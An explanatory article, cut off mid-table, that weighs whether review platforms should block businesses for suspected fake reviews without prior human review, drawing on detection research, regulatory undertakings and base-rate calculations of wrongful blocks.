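# Should platforms block businesses for suspected fake reviews without human review?

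## What platforms do when they suspect fake reviews

Review platforms such as Google Maps, Trustpilot and Amazon publish customers' ratings of businesses and products, and many people use those ratings to choose a plumber or a place to eat. A good rating is worth money, so some people fake it. The platforms run software that finds and removes fake reviews. Several also penalise the reviewed business, which can hurt honest owners. The dispute is over whether software may impose these penalties alone or a person must look at the case first.

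Suppose a restaurant that normally gets two or three reviews a week receives forty five-star reviews in one weekend, mostly from accounts with little history. The owner may have bought them. A television programme may have featured the restaurant, or a nephew may have asked everyone at a large wedding to post something. A competitor may even have paid for the reviews to get the restaurant punished. The platform can hold back only the forty reviews, or it can go further and stop all reviewing of the restaurant for a month, hide the ratings it earned over ten years, or take down its page. Waiting for an employee to investigate leaves diners trusting a bought rating if the owner did buy the reviews, but acting immediately drives customers away from the restaurant even if the owner is innocent.

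### One party, many accounts

A *review sybil attack* is the use of many accounts, controlled or paid by one party, to post reviews that pass for independent customers' opinions. The name comes from computer security. In *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 Microsoft Research paper, Douceur used the term, which he credits to Brian Zill, for forging multiple identities in a peer-to-peer network. In such a network, strangers' computers share work such as storing copies of a file, and keeping a file on five computers protects it only if they are separate machines. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one participant can always pass for several, except under assumptions that no large network meets. A participant with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can present ten identities even if the network tests everybody at the same moment. If the network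 tests newcomers one after another, there is no limit, because the attacker can use the same machine for each test.

Star ratings depend on the same kind of redundancy, since forty reviews are stronger evidence than one only if they come from forty people. Konjevod applied this to reputation systems, noting that anyone who can create fake identities can also give them fake reputations, which makes reputations meaningless. The analogy with peer-to-peer networks is imperfect, because a review platform is a central authority and could in principle demand a receipt or an identity document from every reviewer. But where accounts are easy to open, an attacker can open many of them, and the platform has to detect fakes from their timing, wording and links to one another.

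Fake reviews take three common forms. A business may boost itself. A rival or an extortionist may post bad reviews. *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026), by a Google product manager, describes scammers who demand payment for removing fake one-star reviews. An outsider may also buy positive reviews for a business to get it punished, which only makes sense on a platform that punishes businesses for fake reviews. The temptation is greatest where the penalty depends on who gains from the reviews. Linklaters' *Fake reviews*, a law firm's analysis of promises that Google made to the British consumer regulator, describes sanctions for businesses "benefiting from" fake reviews. A restaurant can benefit from reviews it never ordered, and these look the same on the page as reviews the owner bought.

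### From a filtered review to a banned owner

Software screens every review first. Google sends each review to its moderation system as soon as someone posts it. It calls machines its "first line of defense" and uses people for judgements that need more nuance. Google has little choice given the volume, which *How machine learning keeps contributed content helpful* put at around 20 million contributions a day in 2023, including photos and opening hours as well as reviews.

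Once the software has flagged the restaurant's forty reviews, the platform can respond with measures that vary widely in severity. A *block* is any measure that cuts a business off from customers on a platform, from freezing its reviews to removing its profile or account. Filtering and warnings are milder and don't count as blocks.

| Measure, mildest first | What happens to the restaurant | A block? |
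|---|---|---|
| Filter single reviews | The forty reviews never appear, or vanish after posting | No |
| Show a public warning | Visitors read that the platform removed fake reviews | No |
| Freeze new reviews | Nobody can add a rating for a set period | Yes |
| Hide all reviews | Ten years of genuine ratings also vanish for a set period | Yes |
| Suspend the profile | The page stops showing, or the owner loses access to it | Yes |
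| Ban the owner's account | Every profile under the account goes down, including a second restaurant with no suspect reviews | Yes |

The order is approximate. A month without new ratings would barely affect a restaurant that already has 900, but every visitor to its page would see a warning. For a restaurant that opened last week, the month without ratings might do more harm than the warning.

Google, for example, combines these measures. *Business Profile restrictions for policy violations* lists three penalties that Google may apply if it determines that an owner broke its policy on fake engagement, which covers fake and paid-for reviews. Google may block new reviews for a set period, hide existing reviews for a set period, and show a warning on the profile that it removed fake reviews. It also removes the offending reviews. Google emails the owner if it plans to apply a restriction, and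 the owner can appeal.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Business Profile Restrictions & Penalties Are Additive* (2026), a trade-press item from July, gives examples of how long the set period lasts. It reproduces an email to a business on which Google had found "additional incentivised reviews" after an earlier violation. For two months customers could neither post reviews nor see past ones, and they saw a warning that Google had removed suspicious reviews. Google thus applied three of the measures in the table at once. Ben Fisher, who made the email public, gave the first restriction as one month. One email and one person's account of earlier practice would be thin evidence alone, but they fit what Google had agreed to in Britain.

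In January 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British consumer and competition regulator, announced that Google had signed undertakings on fake reviews. The CMA said that businesses that boost their ratings with fake reviews would face warnings and have their review function deactivated, and that those that do so repeatedly would have all their reviews deleted for six months or more. Linklaters gives the durations as at least 30 days, then 60, then 180. The two-month repeat restriction matches the 60-day step. The undertakings cover only UK businesses, but Google told the CMA that it planned to extend the programme to others, including businesses in the EU, by the end of 2025.

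Platforms can take harsher measures against owners who keep breaking the rules. In its overview of profile policies, Google warns that merchants with a pattern of violations may lose access to their profiles, and that restricting a merchant's account suspends every associated profile. A profile created through another Google product can also be suspended because of a problem with the merchant's account on that product. These rules apply to violations in general, so they don't show how often fake reviews alone lead to a suspension. Under undertakings that Amazon gave in June 2025, sellers who use fake reviews to inflate their ratings can lose the right to sell on the site, according to Lewis Silkin's *Amazon gives undertakings to CMA on fake and misleading reviews* (2025).

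A platform may freeze a business's reviews without accusing it of anything. Samantaray explains that when a profile gets a sudden wave of spam, Google removes the fake reviews, pauses new ones, alerts the owner and displays a banner telling visitors why. Google may also freeze reviews of a place that is drawing poor ratings for reasons unrelated to the business. An extortionist's victim will probably welcome a freeze. The same measure can therefore protect or penalise the restaurant, depending on who the platform thinks is behind the forty reviews.

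### The scale of enforcement

Samantaray reports that in 2025 Google blocked or removed over 292 million reviews that broke its policies and published more than a billion. It blocked or removed about 800,000 reviews a day on average. Google also removed over 13 million fake Business Profiles and placed posting restrictions on more than 782,000 accounts.

The first total covers reviews, the second covers profiles that were themselves fake, such as listings for a locksmith who doesn't exist, and the third covers accounts that lost the ability to post. None of them counts real businesses that Google blocked over fake reviews. Google credits "advanced systems and expert analysts" with the work on reviews but doesn't say how much each did, so the totals don't show how many decisions a person made. They also don't show how many decisions were wrong.

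Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which European law requires, states that Google took 43.26 million actions on Maps in the EU on its own initiative in the first half of 2025. Automated detection led to 42.86 million of them, or 99%. That share includes both what Google's software removed itself and what it passed to people.

Almost all of the 43 million actions restricted the visibility of content. Only 30,678 restricted someone's use of the service, about one in 1,400, or 170 a day across the EU. That isn't a count of blocked businesses, because Google doesn't separate businesses from reviewers in this figure and may well count freezing or hiding reviews as a visibility restriction. Still, the gap suggests that the amount of filtering is a poor guide to the number of blocks. People can't be expected to check each of 800,000 reviews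 a day before the platform acts, but they might be able to check each block.

### Errors, human review and appeal

Any system that sorts fake from genuine makes two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* occurs when the system treats something innocent as a violation, and a *false negative* occurs when it misses a violation. Google (2022) gives an example of how false positives can arise. If its models learned the word "gay" only as a term of abuse, they might remove reviews that recommend a gay owner's business. The company has human operators run regular quality tests to prevent such errors.

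A platform can make both mistakes about a single review or a whole business, and it can be right about the reviews but wrong about the business. Suppose all forty of the restaurant's reviews are fake and a competitor bought them. The software correctly flagged them, but if the platform then freezes the restaurant's profile as a penalty, it commits a *wrongful block*, a block on a business that did not commit the violation that prompted it. A false negative at the business level is a restaurant that did buy its reviews and goes unpunished, which harms diners and honest restaurants nearby.

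Accuracy figures usually concern the lower level. For its EU report, Google had people judge a random sample of all contributions to Maps, and the automated decisions matched theirs in 88% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 92%. The sample included photos and factual edits as well as reviews, and the figure combines false positives with false negatives, so the share of blocks that are wrongful could be much lower or much higher than 12%.

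*Prior human review* is a decision by a person with the power to stop a block, made before the block takes effect. People who label examples to train the software, or who check samples of its decisions afterwards, don't provide this review because they can't stop a particular block before it starts. An email announcing a restriction doesn't count either, though it may give the owner time to object. Google's restriction policy uses the phrase "we determine", which fits a decision by an employee or a program equally well.

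An *appeal* is a blocked business's request that the platform decide again. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about content and accounts in two years under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That total covers every kind of content and account. But appeals reveal only the errors that somebody contests. On Google Shopping, where the decisions mostly concern product listings, EU owners appealed fewer than 0.07% of automated actions in the first half of 2025, and Google overturned 71% of the appeals that it closed. Those numbers don't show whether the rest of the actions were correct or the owners just didn't bother to appeal.

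Human review before a block may let suspect reviews go on misleading people during the delay, while an appeal afterwards leaves the business blocked until it is decided. An owner who wins an appeal three weeks into a 30-day restriction gets back only nine days. Travers Smith's *Fake reviews*, a law firm's briefing of July 2025, explains that Google's British undertakings allow it to delay a first sanction and to suspend it during an appeal, provided the appeal doesn't drag on. A repeat sanction has to start immediately, even if the owner appeals. The same briefing notes that the threshold for sanctions was undisclosed, so owners can't tell how much evidence is enough.

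A single yes or no to automatic blocking would treat very different measures alike. Holding back forty of a restaurant's reviews for a day on weak evidence is a small matter, but banning the owner's account on the same evidence is serious. Duration also matters. A *holding pause*, a short restriction that prevents further damage while someone examines the case and then expires on its own, harms the restaurant far less than two months without reviews. The question is which measures a platform may apply before a person decides, on what evidence, and for how long.

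## From suspicious reviews to a suspected business

A high fraud score for the restaurant's forty reviews can support three separate claims. The reviews may be coordinated, meaning the people behind them followed a common plan. They may be false, meaning the reviewers either never ate there or were rewarded for their praise. And the restaurant may have arranged them. Penalizing the restaurant makes sense only if it arranged the reviews, which is the hardest of the three claims to establish from the reviews themselves.

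*Attribution* is the step from concluding that reviews are fake to concluding that the business arranged them. The restaurant's busy weekend has several possible explanations, and some fit only one or two of the claims.

| What happened | Coordinated? | False? | Arranged by the restaurant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner bought the reviews | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A wedding party agreed to post about its dinner | Yes | No | No |
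| A television programme featured the restaurant | No | Mostly not | No |
| Diners posted over the restaurant's wifi | No | No | No |
| A waiter got his cousins to post | Yes | Yes | Depends on the platform's rule |
| A rival bought the reviews | Yes | Yes | No |

The platform can look for signs of coordination in its own logs, such as the timing of reviews and whether the accounts share devices or a history. To tell whether a review is false, it needs evidence of whether the reviewer visited or was offered a reward. A receipt doesn't prove that a review is honest, because some sellers refund genuine purchases in exchange for five stars. Evidence that the restaurant arranged the reviews, such as a payment to a broker or an instruction to staff, is mostly outside the platform.

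The chance of wrongly blaming a business grows with each step of the inference. Suppose 95% of the groups of reviews that a platform flags are coordinated, 90% of those consist of false reviews, and the business arranged 80% of the false ones. The business would then be responsible for fake reviews in 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 68% of the flagged groups. The platform could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy at spotting coordination, but if it penalised the business every time, nearly a third of those penalties would fall on businesses that had arranged no fake reviews.

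### How software finds suspicious reviews

The simplest detectors look for bursts. They calculate how many reviews a business normally gets and flag any period with far more. The restaurant gets two or three a week, so a weekend should bring about one. If customers posted independently of each other, forty in a weekend would practically never happen. But customers don't post independently after a television feature, so the tiny probability rules out chance but not genuine reviews.

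Zheng, Xue and colleagues considered burst detection unreliable for this reason in *Smoke Screener or Straight Shooter*, their 2018 study of the Chinese review site Dianping. Offline promotions produced similar jumps, and stores would hand out discount coupons in return for favourable reviews. The coupons are an awkward example of an innocent burst, because the store arranged the praise, even without a network of paid accounts, and Google would treat that as a violation.

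Platforms also use device and connection data, which readers of reviews can't see, to group accounts that have used the same phone or internet address. Twenty accounts on one phone strongly suggest one person, but twenty phones on one connection are much weaker evidence because a household, an office or a café can share a connection. According to NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*, Tripadvisor's detection increasingly relies on how people post, including sudden spikes and attempts to mask an internet address, rather than on what they write.

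Other detectors look for accounts that keep reviewing the same places. *Graph Learning for Fake Review Detection* describes earlier work that found fake reviewers tend to be active on the same products in the same short periods. Zheng and colleagues used this pattern to build ELSIEDET, a system aimed at "elite" accounts. These accounts hide a few paid reviews among many ordinary ones and can earn up to twenty times as much per task as a basic fake account.

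ELSIEDET works in three stages. It begins by comparing accounts in pairs. Two reviews match if they rate the same store within a set time of each other and both give one star or both give five. The similarity of two accounts is the number of their reviews that have a match, divided by the total number they have written. If each account has written ten reviews and six of them match the other's, the similarity is 12/20, or 0.6. The software links pairs above a threshold and gathers densely linked accounts into communities. Some communities are just neighbours who go to the same places, so a classifier separates these from the suspicious ones. It was trained on 170 communities that five students labelled by hand.

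Next, for each suspicious community and each store it reviewed, the software finds when the campaign ran by trimming the quiet weeks from both ends of the record. Finally, it looks for other accounts that posted during those campaigns. An ordinary diner may visit during one campaign, but an account that posts during many of them probably works for the organisers.

The researchers ran ELSIEDET on about ten million reviews and flagged some 34,000 accounts, of which 12,292 were elite. They inspected 1,000 randomly chosen elite accounts by hand and confirmed 90.7% of them, based on participation in many campaigns, ratings that matched the campaign's aim, and unusual timing. The software had relied on much the same evidence, so the inspection shows that people saw the same pattern in the data, but it couldn't independently show that a reviewer had never visited the store.

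It also didn't test who had paid. Zheng and colleagues treat the boosted stores as the paying customers. They had some evidence for this: during a month undercover among the organisers, they learned of one store that got 500 fake reviews for about $3,000. Stores are probably behind many such campaigns, but that doesn't establish that each of the 1,244 restaurants ELSIEDET marked as boosted paid for its reviews. Those restaurants were 5.5% of the restaurants in the data. The share on Dianping as a whole may well be lower, because the researchers started collecting from four stores they already knew to be boosted.

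ELSIEDET can also raise an early alarm when a store receives more than seven reviews from known elite accounts within a week. Using only the first quarter of each campaign, it identified 57% of campaigns. The average campaign lasted 68 days, so about 17 days of fake reviews would appear before the alarm. Taking another day for a person to review the case would add only modestly to that delay.

### Watching the buyers instead

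Most researchers who study fake review detection have to guess which reviews are fake before they can test anything. In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) avoided this by starting with the private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. Sellers post pictures of a product there and refund the price to people who buy it and leave five stars. Research assistants sampled about 1,500 products from these groups, so the researchers had direct evidence that somebody had arranged reviews for each product before they calculated anything about it. For comparison, they took 2,714 competing products from Amazon's search results.

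They then drew a network that links any two products with a reviewer in common. One of the two most useful measures was a product's clustering coefficient, the share of pairs among its neighbours (the products linked to it) that also have a reviewer in common. A product with four neighbours has six pairs, so if five of them share a reviewer, the coefficient is 5/6, or 0.83. Ordinary products draw their reviewers from millions of customers, so their neighbours rarely share a reviewer. Coefficients tend to be higher for products with bought reviews, because the sellers all recruit from the same fairly small pool of reviewers.

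He and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest, using each type of evidence separately and then all of it together.

| Evidence | Review buyers caught | Comparison products flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Network of shared reviewers | 80% | 16% |
| Ratings, timing and other metadata | 75% | 14% |
| Wording | 56% | 7% |
| Images | 34% | 21% |
| All combined | 83% | 12% |

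Detection based on wording produced the fewest false alarms but missed 44% of the sellers who bought fake reviews. In Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews?*, Hollenbeck explains that text-based methods are weak because people who write fake reviews have a strong financial incentive to get past Amazon's filter, so they try to sound authentic. A network of shared reviewers is harder to disguise because a seller would have to find reviewers whom no other buyer of fake reviews uses.

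The 12% error rate in the last row is a concern for banning sellers automatically. It may be an overestimate, because the researchers hadn't verified that the comparison products were honest, and some of those products' sellers may have recruited reviewers elsewhere. The number of innocent businesses banned at such a rate would depend on the base rate, the share of checked businesses that really commit the violation.

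The researchers also tried the network approach without knowing who had bought reviews. They sorted 65,000 home and kitchen products into twenty clusters. Two of these clusters held only 3.4% of the products but about 70% of those that the researchers' classifier marked as likely buyers. In one of the two, the classifier marked 83% of the products. Hollenbeck told UCLA Anderson Review that if Amazon found a cluster like this, it would be "reasonable to suspect that cluster contains fake review buyers". His wording is careful, since suspicion of a cluster extends to every product in it, and the classifier left 17% of the products unmarked even in this one.

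In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) use only public data. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews that their method found on Amazon, 87% belonged to products that observers had independently seen in Facebook recruitment groups. The sellers of the other products may have recruited in groups that nobody was watching, or they may be innocent. Checking for a match with outside evidence is still a better test than asking people whether they see the same pattern as the software.

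### Discounting ratings without accusing anyone

Attribution matters less if the platform doesn't punish anyone. *Iolaus* (Molavi Kakhki, Kliman-Silver and Mislove, 2013) proposes that a review site limit how much suspicious ratings count instead of deciding which accounts are fake. The system works on sites where members can declare friendships, and it treats each friendship as a pipe that carries at most one unit. When someone looks up a restaurant, each of its reviewers sends as much as the pipes allow towards that person, and the amount that arrives becomes the weight of the reviewer's rating. A fraudster with three friendships to honest members can deliver at most three units in total, however many accounts she runs.

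That doesn't stop a restaurant from paying real people for praise. Iolaus therefore also converts each rating into a rank among the same person's other ratings. Most members have rated very little, so a five-star rating from one of them carries little information, and a restaurant gains little by buying it.

The designers of Iolaus tested it on about two million Yelp ratings of 39,000 businesses in two cities. They report that it resisted both fake accounts and bought ratings, and didn't harm the rankings when there was no attack. An honest wedding party whose members are friends mainly with each other could lose influence, much as a group of fake accounts would. But the restaurant would lose only part of the benefit of forty reviews, and its page and older ratings would stay up. A site that doesn't record friendships would need another way to limit an attacker's influence.

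### A ride-hailing company's method

*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) describes a more recent method from two people who work on fraud at Grab, a Southeast Asian company that offers rides, deliveries and payments. The paper starts from the fraudster's costs. Registering thousands of fake customers is cheap, but getting money out is expensive because each account that receives payments needs an identity check or an accomplice. Many fake customers therefore end up paying a few drivers or merchants.

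The method takes a clue that is too weak to justify a block, such as a phone with its manufacturer's restrictions removed, and counts how often it occurs among each recipient's transactions. If $s$ of a recipient's $t$ transactions carry the clue, the system calculates an adjusted share:

$$\tilde{p} = \frac{s + Mp}{t + M}$$

Here $p$ is the share of transactions with the clue across the whole platform, and $M$ is the average number of transactions per recipient. The adjustment pulls small recipients towards the average, so that a coincidence or two won't condemn them. The system then scores how far the adjusted share exceeds the platform's:

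$$z = \frac{\tilde{p} - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/t}}$$

Suppose the clue occurs in 5% of all transactions and the average recipient has 200 transactions. A merchant with 1,000 transactions, 990 of them with the clue, gets an adjusted share of 83% and a score of about 114. A merchant with two transactions, both with the clue, gets 5.9% and a score of 0.06. In quiet periods the scores at Grab never rose much above 30, so He and Loh recommend raising an alert when a score reaches 40.

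He and Loh tested the method on two real frauds. In one, during the second half of 2025, fake passengers used promotional codes to take free trips with colluding drivers. Many honest passengers use codes too, and only about 16% of the passengers with this clue were confirmed fraudsters. When He and Loh replayed one day's records from the height of the fraud, the method picked out 59 drivers and 3,196 passengers connected to them. Grab's analysts blocked 2,994 of those passengers after manual review, a precision of 93.7%. With the alert threshold lowered to 10, precision was 91.0% and the method missed hardly any of the known fraudsters.

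These percentages are for passengers' accounts. Drivers are more comparable to reviewed restaurants, but He and Loh give no precision for them. He and Loh also count a flag as correct if Grab's own analysts agreed with it, so if an analyst wrongly blocked a flagged passenger, the mistake raised the reported precision.

The other fraud involved stolen credit cards. On the sampled day the method flagged 466 users, and only 81 of them (17%) were on the police list of confirmed fraudsters. But the list was badly incomplete. When the researchers checked 20 of the other 385 users about fifteen months later, all 20 accounts had been shut down. From this they estimated that at least 87% of the flagged users were fraudsters, assuming every shutdown was correct.

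Even with these results, Grab blocks accounts only after an analyst has reviewed the case, and the people affected can appeal. The software raises an alert about a driver or merchant and attaches a list of suspicious users. Human review before blocking is practical here because the analysts check recipients rather than customers. On the sampled day in the replayed records, they would have had 59 drivers to check in the promotion case and seven merchants in the card case. He and Loh think analysts could review the seven merchants within minutes.

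Although He and Loh expect the method to work on fake reviews too, they haven't tested it on actual fake reviews. Their closest test planted artificial attacks in a set of real Amazon reviews. When an attack was dense enough to detect, 92% of the users flagged were planted. The products at the centre of each attack were guilty by design, so the test couldn't include a product that a rival had framed.

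Responsibility is also harder to establish for fake reviews than for fake rides. A driver who collects the fare for a trip that never happened has to take part in the fraud, but a restaurant can receive forty fake reviews without doing anything. Even in payments, a business linked to fraud may be innocent, because fraudsters also spend stolen money at ordinary shops that sell easily resold goods, such as gift cards.

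### Four hard cases

A café that offers free wifi and reminds its customers to leave a review may collect dozens of reviews from one internet address. A score like Grab's would rise with the café's popularity because, for a given share of suspicious posts, it grows roughly with the square root of the number of suspicious posts. The shared address is partly evidence in the café's favour because it suggests that the reviewers were on the premises, but the owner could also be posting from the back office. Separate phones whose accounts have ordinary histories of reviewing other businesses would point to customers, while twenty accounts on one phone would point to the owner or an employee.

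Honest customers' reviews can also resemble a campaign when the customers all came on the same day. In a forum post, *7 legitimate class attendee reviews removed repost blocked every official channel exhausted* (2026), a trainer complains that seven people from one class left Google reviews on 22 July and that all seven reviews soon disappeared. The account is unverified and doesn't establish why the reviews disappeared. Google hadn't suspended the trainer's profile, so the trainer lost only the seven reviews.

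People who review a restaurant after a television feature should have little in common apart from the date. ELSIEDET would give two of them with long review histories a low similarity score, because the restaurant is only a small part of what they have reviewed. Two newcomers who both gave the restaurant five stars and have reviewed nothing else would score 1, the maximum, so the software might group them, and the classifier would then have to distinguish them from a campaign. Some viewers may post praise without having eaten at the restaurant. Their reviews are false, and a platform has good reason to remove them, but the owner has done nothing wrong. A platform could often resolve such a case by asking the owner what happened that weekend and checking the answer.

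Fake reviews arranged by staff are harder to judge, because the business is involved even if its owner isn't. Tripadvisor (2025) linked 360,000 of the reviews it removed to schemes in which businesses reward employees for positive reviews. Becky Foley, its head of trust and safety, told CNBC that employees then ask a parent, a friend or a cousin to post a review that mentions them by name. An owner who offers a bonus for every mention may not have wanted reviews of invented visits, although they are easy to foresee. A waiter who asks relatives for such reviews without any bonus scheme leaves the same traces.

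Whether a block would be wrongful here depends on the platform's rule. If the platform forbids reviews by anyone connected with the business, the restaurant has broken the rule even if the owner didn't know about them. But if it forbids owners to arrange fake reviews, the reviews by the waiter's cousins don't show that the owner did so. A warning is useful in both cases, because an owner who didn't know can stop the reviews, and one who carries on can no longer claim ignorance. Tripadvisor warned around 9,000 businesses about incentivised reviews in 2024.

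The platform has the least to go on when a rival buys praise for the restaurant, because the reviews are coordinated and false, just as they would be if a dishonest owner had bought them. Sherry He and colleagues want Amazon to act against sellers, but they warn that bans are costly if the detector makes mistakes and could give sellers a "perverse incentive" to buy fake reviews for their competitors. They would prefer that Amazon make a suspected product less visible, by enough to cancel what the seller gained. A rival would then have much less reason to frame anyone.

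They give no count of such cases. They observed only purchases of positive reviews, and assumed that sellers were buying them for their own products. That is reasonable on Amazon, because whoever recruits the reviewers also refunds the price of the goods, so a rival would be paying for its competitor's sales. A rival wouldn't have that expense on sites where people can review a restaurant without buying anything. An owner's report of the fake reviews is some evidence of innocence, but if platforms treated it as conclusive, guilty owners would start reporting the reviews they had bought.

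### Who posts the fakes that Tripadvisor catches

Tripadvisor identified 2.7 million fake reviews among 31.1 million submissions in 2024, and it sorts them into four categories. "Boosting", which covers positive reviews by owners, employees or anyone else affiliated with a business, made up 54%. NBC DFW gives 39% for "member fraud", which it doesn't define, and 4.8% for paid reviews. That leaves about 2% for vandalism, and Foley calls it a misconception that vandalism makes up most of the fakes. Extortion appears to be rarer still. Travel Industry Today's *In Tripadvisor We Trust* reports that the company removed 814 reviews over complaints of blackmail or threats.

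These figures support the suspicion that a business with fake praise was involved in producing it. They don't show that the owner was involved, because a review by a waiter's cousin may also count as boosting. Tripadvisor also categorised the reviews itself, so if a rival bought praise for a hotel to frame it and Tripadvisor blamed the hotel, those reviews are in the total for boosting or paid reviews. The breakdown therefore can't show how often framing succeeds.

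In Penn State's *Buyer beware*, a marketing professor gives a much higher figure, saying that Tripadvisor removed more than two million suspected fake reviews in 2020 and found the reviewed business responsible for 97% of them. But Hospitality Net's *Tripadvisor Content Moderation Transparency Report Reveals New Data* puts Tripadvisor's own total for that year at just under one million. Because the professor's total is more than twice that, the 97% figure deserves little weight.

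Tripadvisor also counts the businesses it penalises, which Google doesn't. It penalised 34,605 properties for fraud in 2020. In 2022 it lowered the ranking of just over 33,000 businesses and put a red warning badge on 341. Foley says offenders stay on the site with a ranking penalty that lasts a year, and the badge is for repeat offenders.

### Google's failure of July 2026

At the start of July 2026, business owners filled Google's support forums with complaints that their reviews had vanished. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Local Reviews Go Missing For Many Businesses* (2026) reported on 3 July that some had lost thousands. One owner wrote that their public review count, built up over many years, had dropped from about 4,651 to 63 within roughly a day. New reviews weren't appearing either. Many owners said their listings had received a wave of fake reviews shortly beforehand.

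Amy Toman, who was following the problem on LinkedIn, said that after businesses reported fake or spam reviews, Google blocked new reviews on their listings and hid all the existing ones. In at least one case, the rating fell to zero. Google didn't confirm that the reports had caused this. A spokesperson told Search Engine Roundtable that when Google's systems detect suspicious reviews, the company may remove them and temporarily pause reviews on the profile "to prevent further abuse". The spokesperson said Google was investigating and would restore any reviews it had removed incorrectly.

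Toman later relayed Google's statement that it had resolved the issue and that all the missing reviews should be visible again. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google You Have No Reviews Yet* describes a fault later that month that stopped some owners from seeing reviews in the dashboard where they manage their profile. That fault seems to have been unrelated.

The July failure shows that measures against fake reviews can take away genuine reviews from many attacked businesses within days. It is unclear whether reporting the spam caused this, because owners report spam when they are under attack, and the fake reviews alone could have triggered the restriction. Finding out would require comparing attacked businesses that reported the spam with attacked businesses that didn't, which isn't possible with forum complaints.

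We can't calculate an error rate from the complaints either, because owners whose reviews survived had no reason to complain. Google also never said that it had blamed the owners for the fake reviews. A platform can pause reviews to prevent further abuse without deciding who was responsible, but hiding genuine reviews collected over many years goes well beyond a pause. Google didn't say whether an employee had looked at any of these profiles before the reviews disappeared, so we can't tell from this episode how much a human check would have helped.

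## How many blocked businesses are innocent

If we assume an error rate for a platform's software, we can calculate what share of blocked businesses are innocent, which we can't learn from owners' complaints. That share is often far higher than the error rate.

### Rare errors among many honest businesses

*Sensitivity* is the share of guilty businesses that the software flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of honest businesses that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged businesses that are guilty. If the platform blocks every flagged business, precision is also the share of blocked businesses that are guilty.

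A hypothetical platform checks 1,000,000 businesses, 1% of which buy fake reviews. Its software flags 90% of the buyers and 0.5% of the honest businesses, which comes to 9,000 buyers and 4,950 honest businesses. If the platform blocks all 13,950, 64.5% of the blocked businesses are guilty (the software's precision) and 35.5% are innocent, even though the software cleared 99.5% of the honest businesses.

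This happens because honest businesses outnumber buyers of fake reviews by 99 to 1, so even a tiny fraction of them is a large number compared with 9,000 buyers. The platform could truthfully advertise that its software judged 99.4% of businesses correctly, but software that never flagged anyone would have judged 99% correctly.

With base rate $\pi$, sensitivity $s$ and false positive rate $f$, the general formula is

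$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}$$

Even if the software caught all 10,000 buyers, precision would rise only to 66.9%. To reach 99% precision while still catching 9,000 buyers, the platform could wrongly block only about 91 honest businesses. That is a false positive rate of about 0.009%, or one honest business in roughly 10,900, which is less than a fiftieth of the 0.5% rate in the example.

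A platform can reduce false positives by demanding stronger evidence, but it will miss more buyers. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the false positive rate to 0.05% and the sensitivity to 50%. The platform would block 5,000 buyers and 495 honest businesses, a precision of 91%. But it would miss 5,000 buyers, up from 1,000.

Precision also depends heavily on the share of businesses that buy reviews, which a platform may not know. The table changes only that share and keeps the original sensitivity and false positive rate.

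| Share that buys reviews | Buyers blocked | Honest businesses blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 4,995 | 15.3% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 4,950 | 64.5% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 4,750 | 90.5% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 4,500 | 95.2% |

The platform can't work out the base rate from the share of businesses its software flags, because some of those businesses are honest and were flagged by mistake. When 1% of businesses buy fake reviews, the software flags 1.4%. The platform could raise the base rate by checking only businesses with a sudden burst of reviews. But the honest businesses in that group got their reviews after something like a television feature or a big wedding party, and the software is more likely to mistake them for buyers of fake reviews than it is other honest businesses.

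For the same reason, a detector's precision in a research test may not carry over to a whole site. The best classifier that Sherry He and colleagues built from Amazon data caught 83% of the products that had bought reviews and flagged 12% of the comparison products. About 36% of the products in their study were known buyers, so about 79% of the flagged products would be buyers. On a site where only 1% of products had bought reviews, the same classifier would flag 8,300 buyers and 118,800 other products in every million, for a precision of 6.5%. A site would surely set a stricter threshold before it banned anyone, but the 79% figure would not predict how well that threshold worked.

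These figures are for a single check. If the software checked every business monthly and its mistakes were independent each time, it would wrongly flag 5.8% of honest businesses at least once a year, or about 58,000. Many mistakes would probably recur, because a café with free wifi looks equally suspicious every month. The yearly total would then be between 4,950 and 58,000.

### A measured precision, for posts

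Meta publishes its precision for posts, though not for blocks on businesses. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both figures cover the same mistakes, but the second is a share of hundreds of billions of posts, most of which Meta left up, rather than of the posts it removed. Similarly, the platform in the invented example wrongly blocks 0.5% of all businesses, and those make up 35.5% of its blocks.

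An average error rate can hide short periods with many more mistakes. Meta says in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that its rate of mistakes stayed steady in the last quarter of 2025, except for "a very brief period" when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. If the false positive rate in the invented example doubled to 1%, precision would fall to 47.6%, so most of the businesses blocked during that time would be innocent.

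Meta measured its own precision, though, and only for decisions about posts, which don't involve attribution.

A review platform could estimate its own precision by investigating a random sample of its blocks. If it investigated 400 and found 258 of the businesses guilty, it would estimate precision at 64.5%, plus or minus about five percentage points. The investigators would need evidence that the software hadn't already used, such as the owner's explanation or a broker's records. They would still fail to settle some cases. If a fifth stayed unresolved, precision could be anywhere within a range 20 points wide, before allowing for sampling error.

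### Why appeals don't give the error rate

Platforms publish how often they reverse blocks on appeal, but that is not the same as their error rate. Among the 13,950 blocked businesses, suppose 20% of the innocent owners and 5% of the guilty ones appeal. Suppose the platform then reinstates 60% of the innocent appellants and, by mistake, 10% of the guilty ones.

| | Innocent | Guilty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
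| Blocked | 4,950 | 9,000 | 13,950 |
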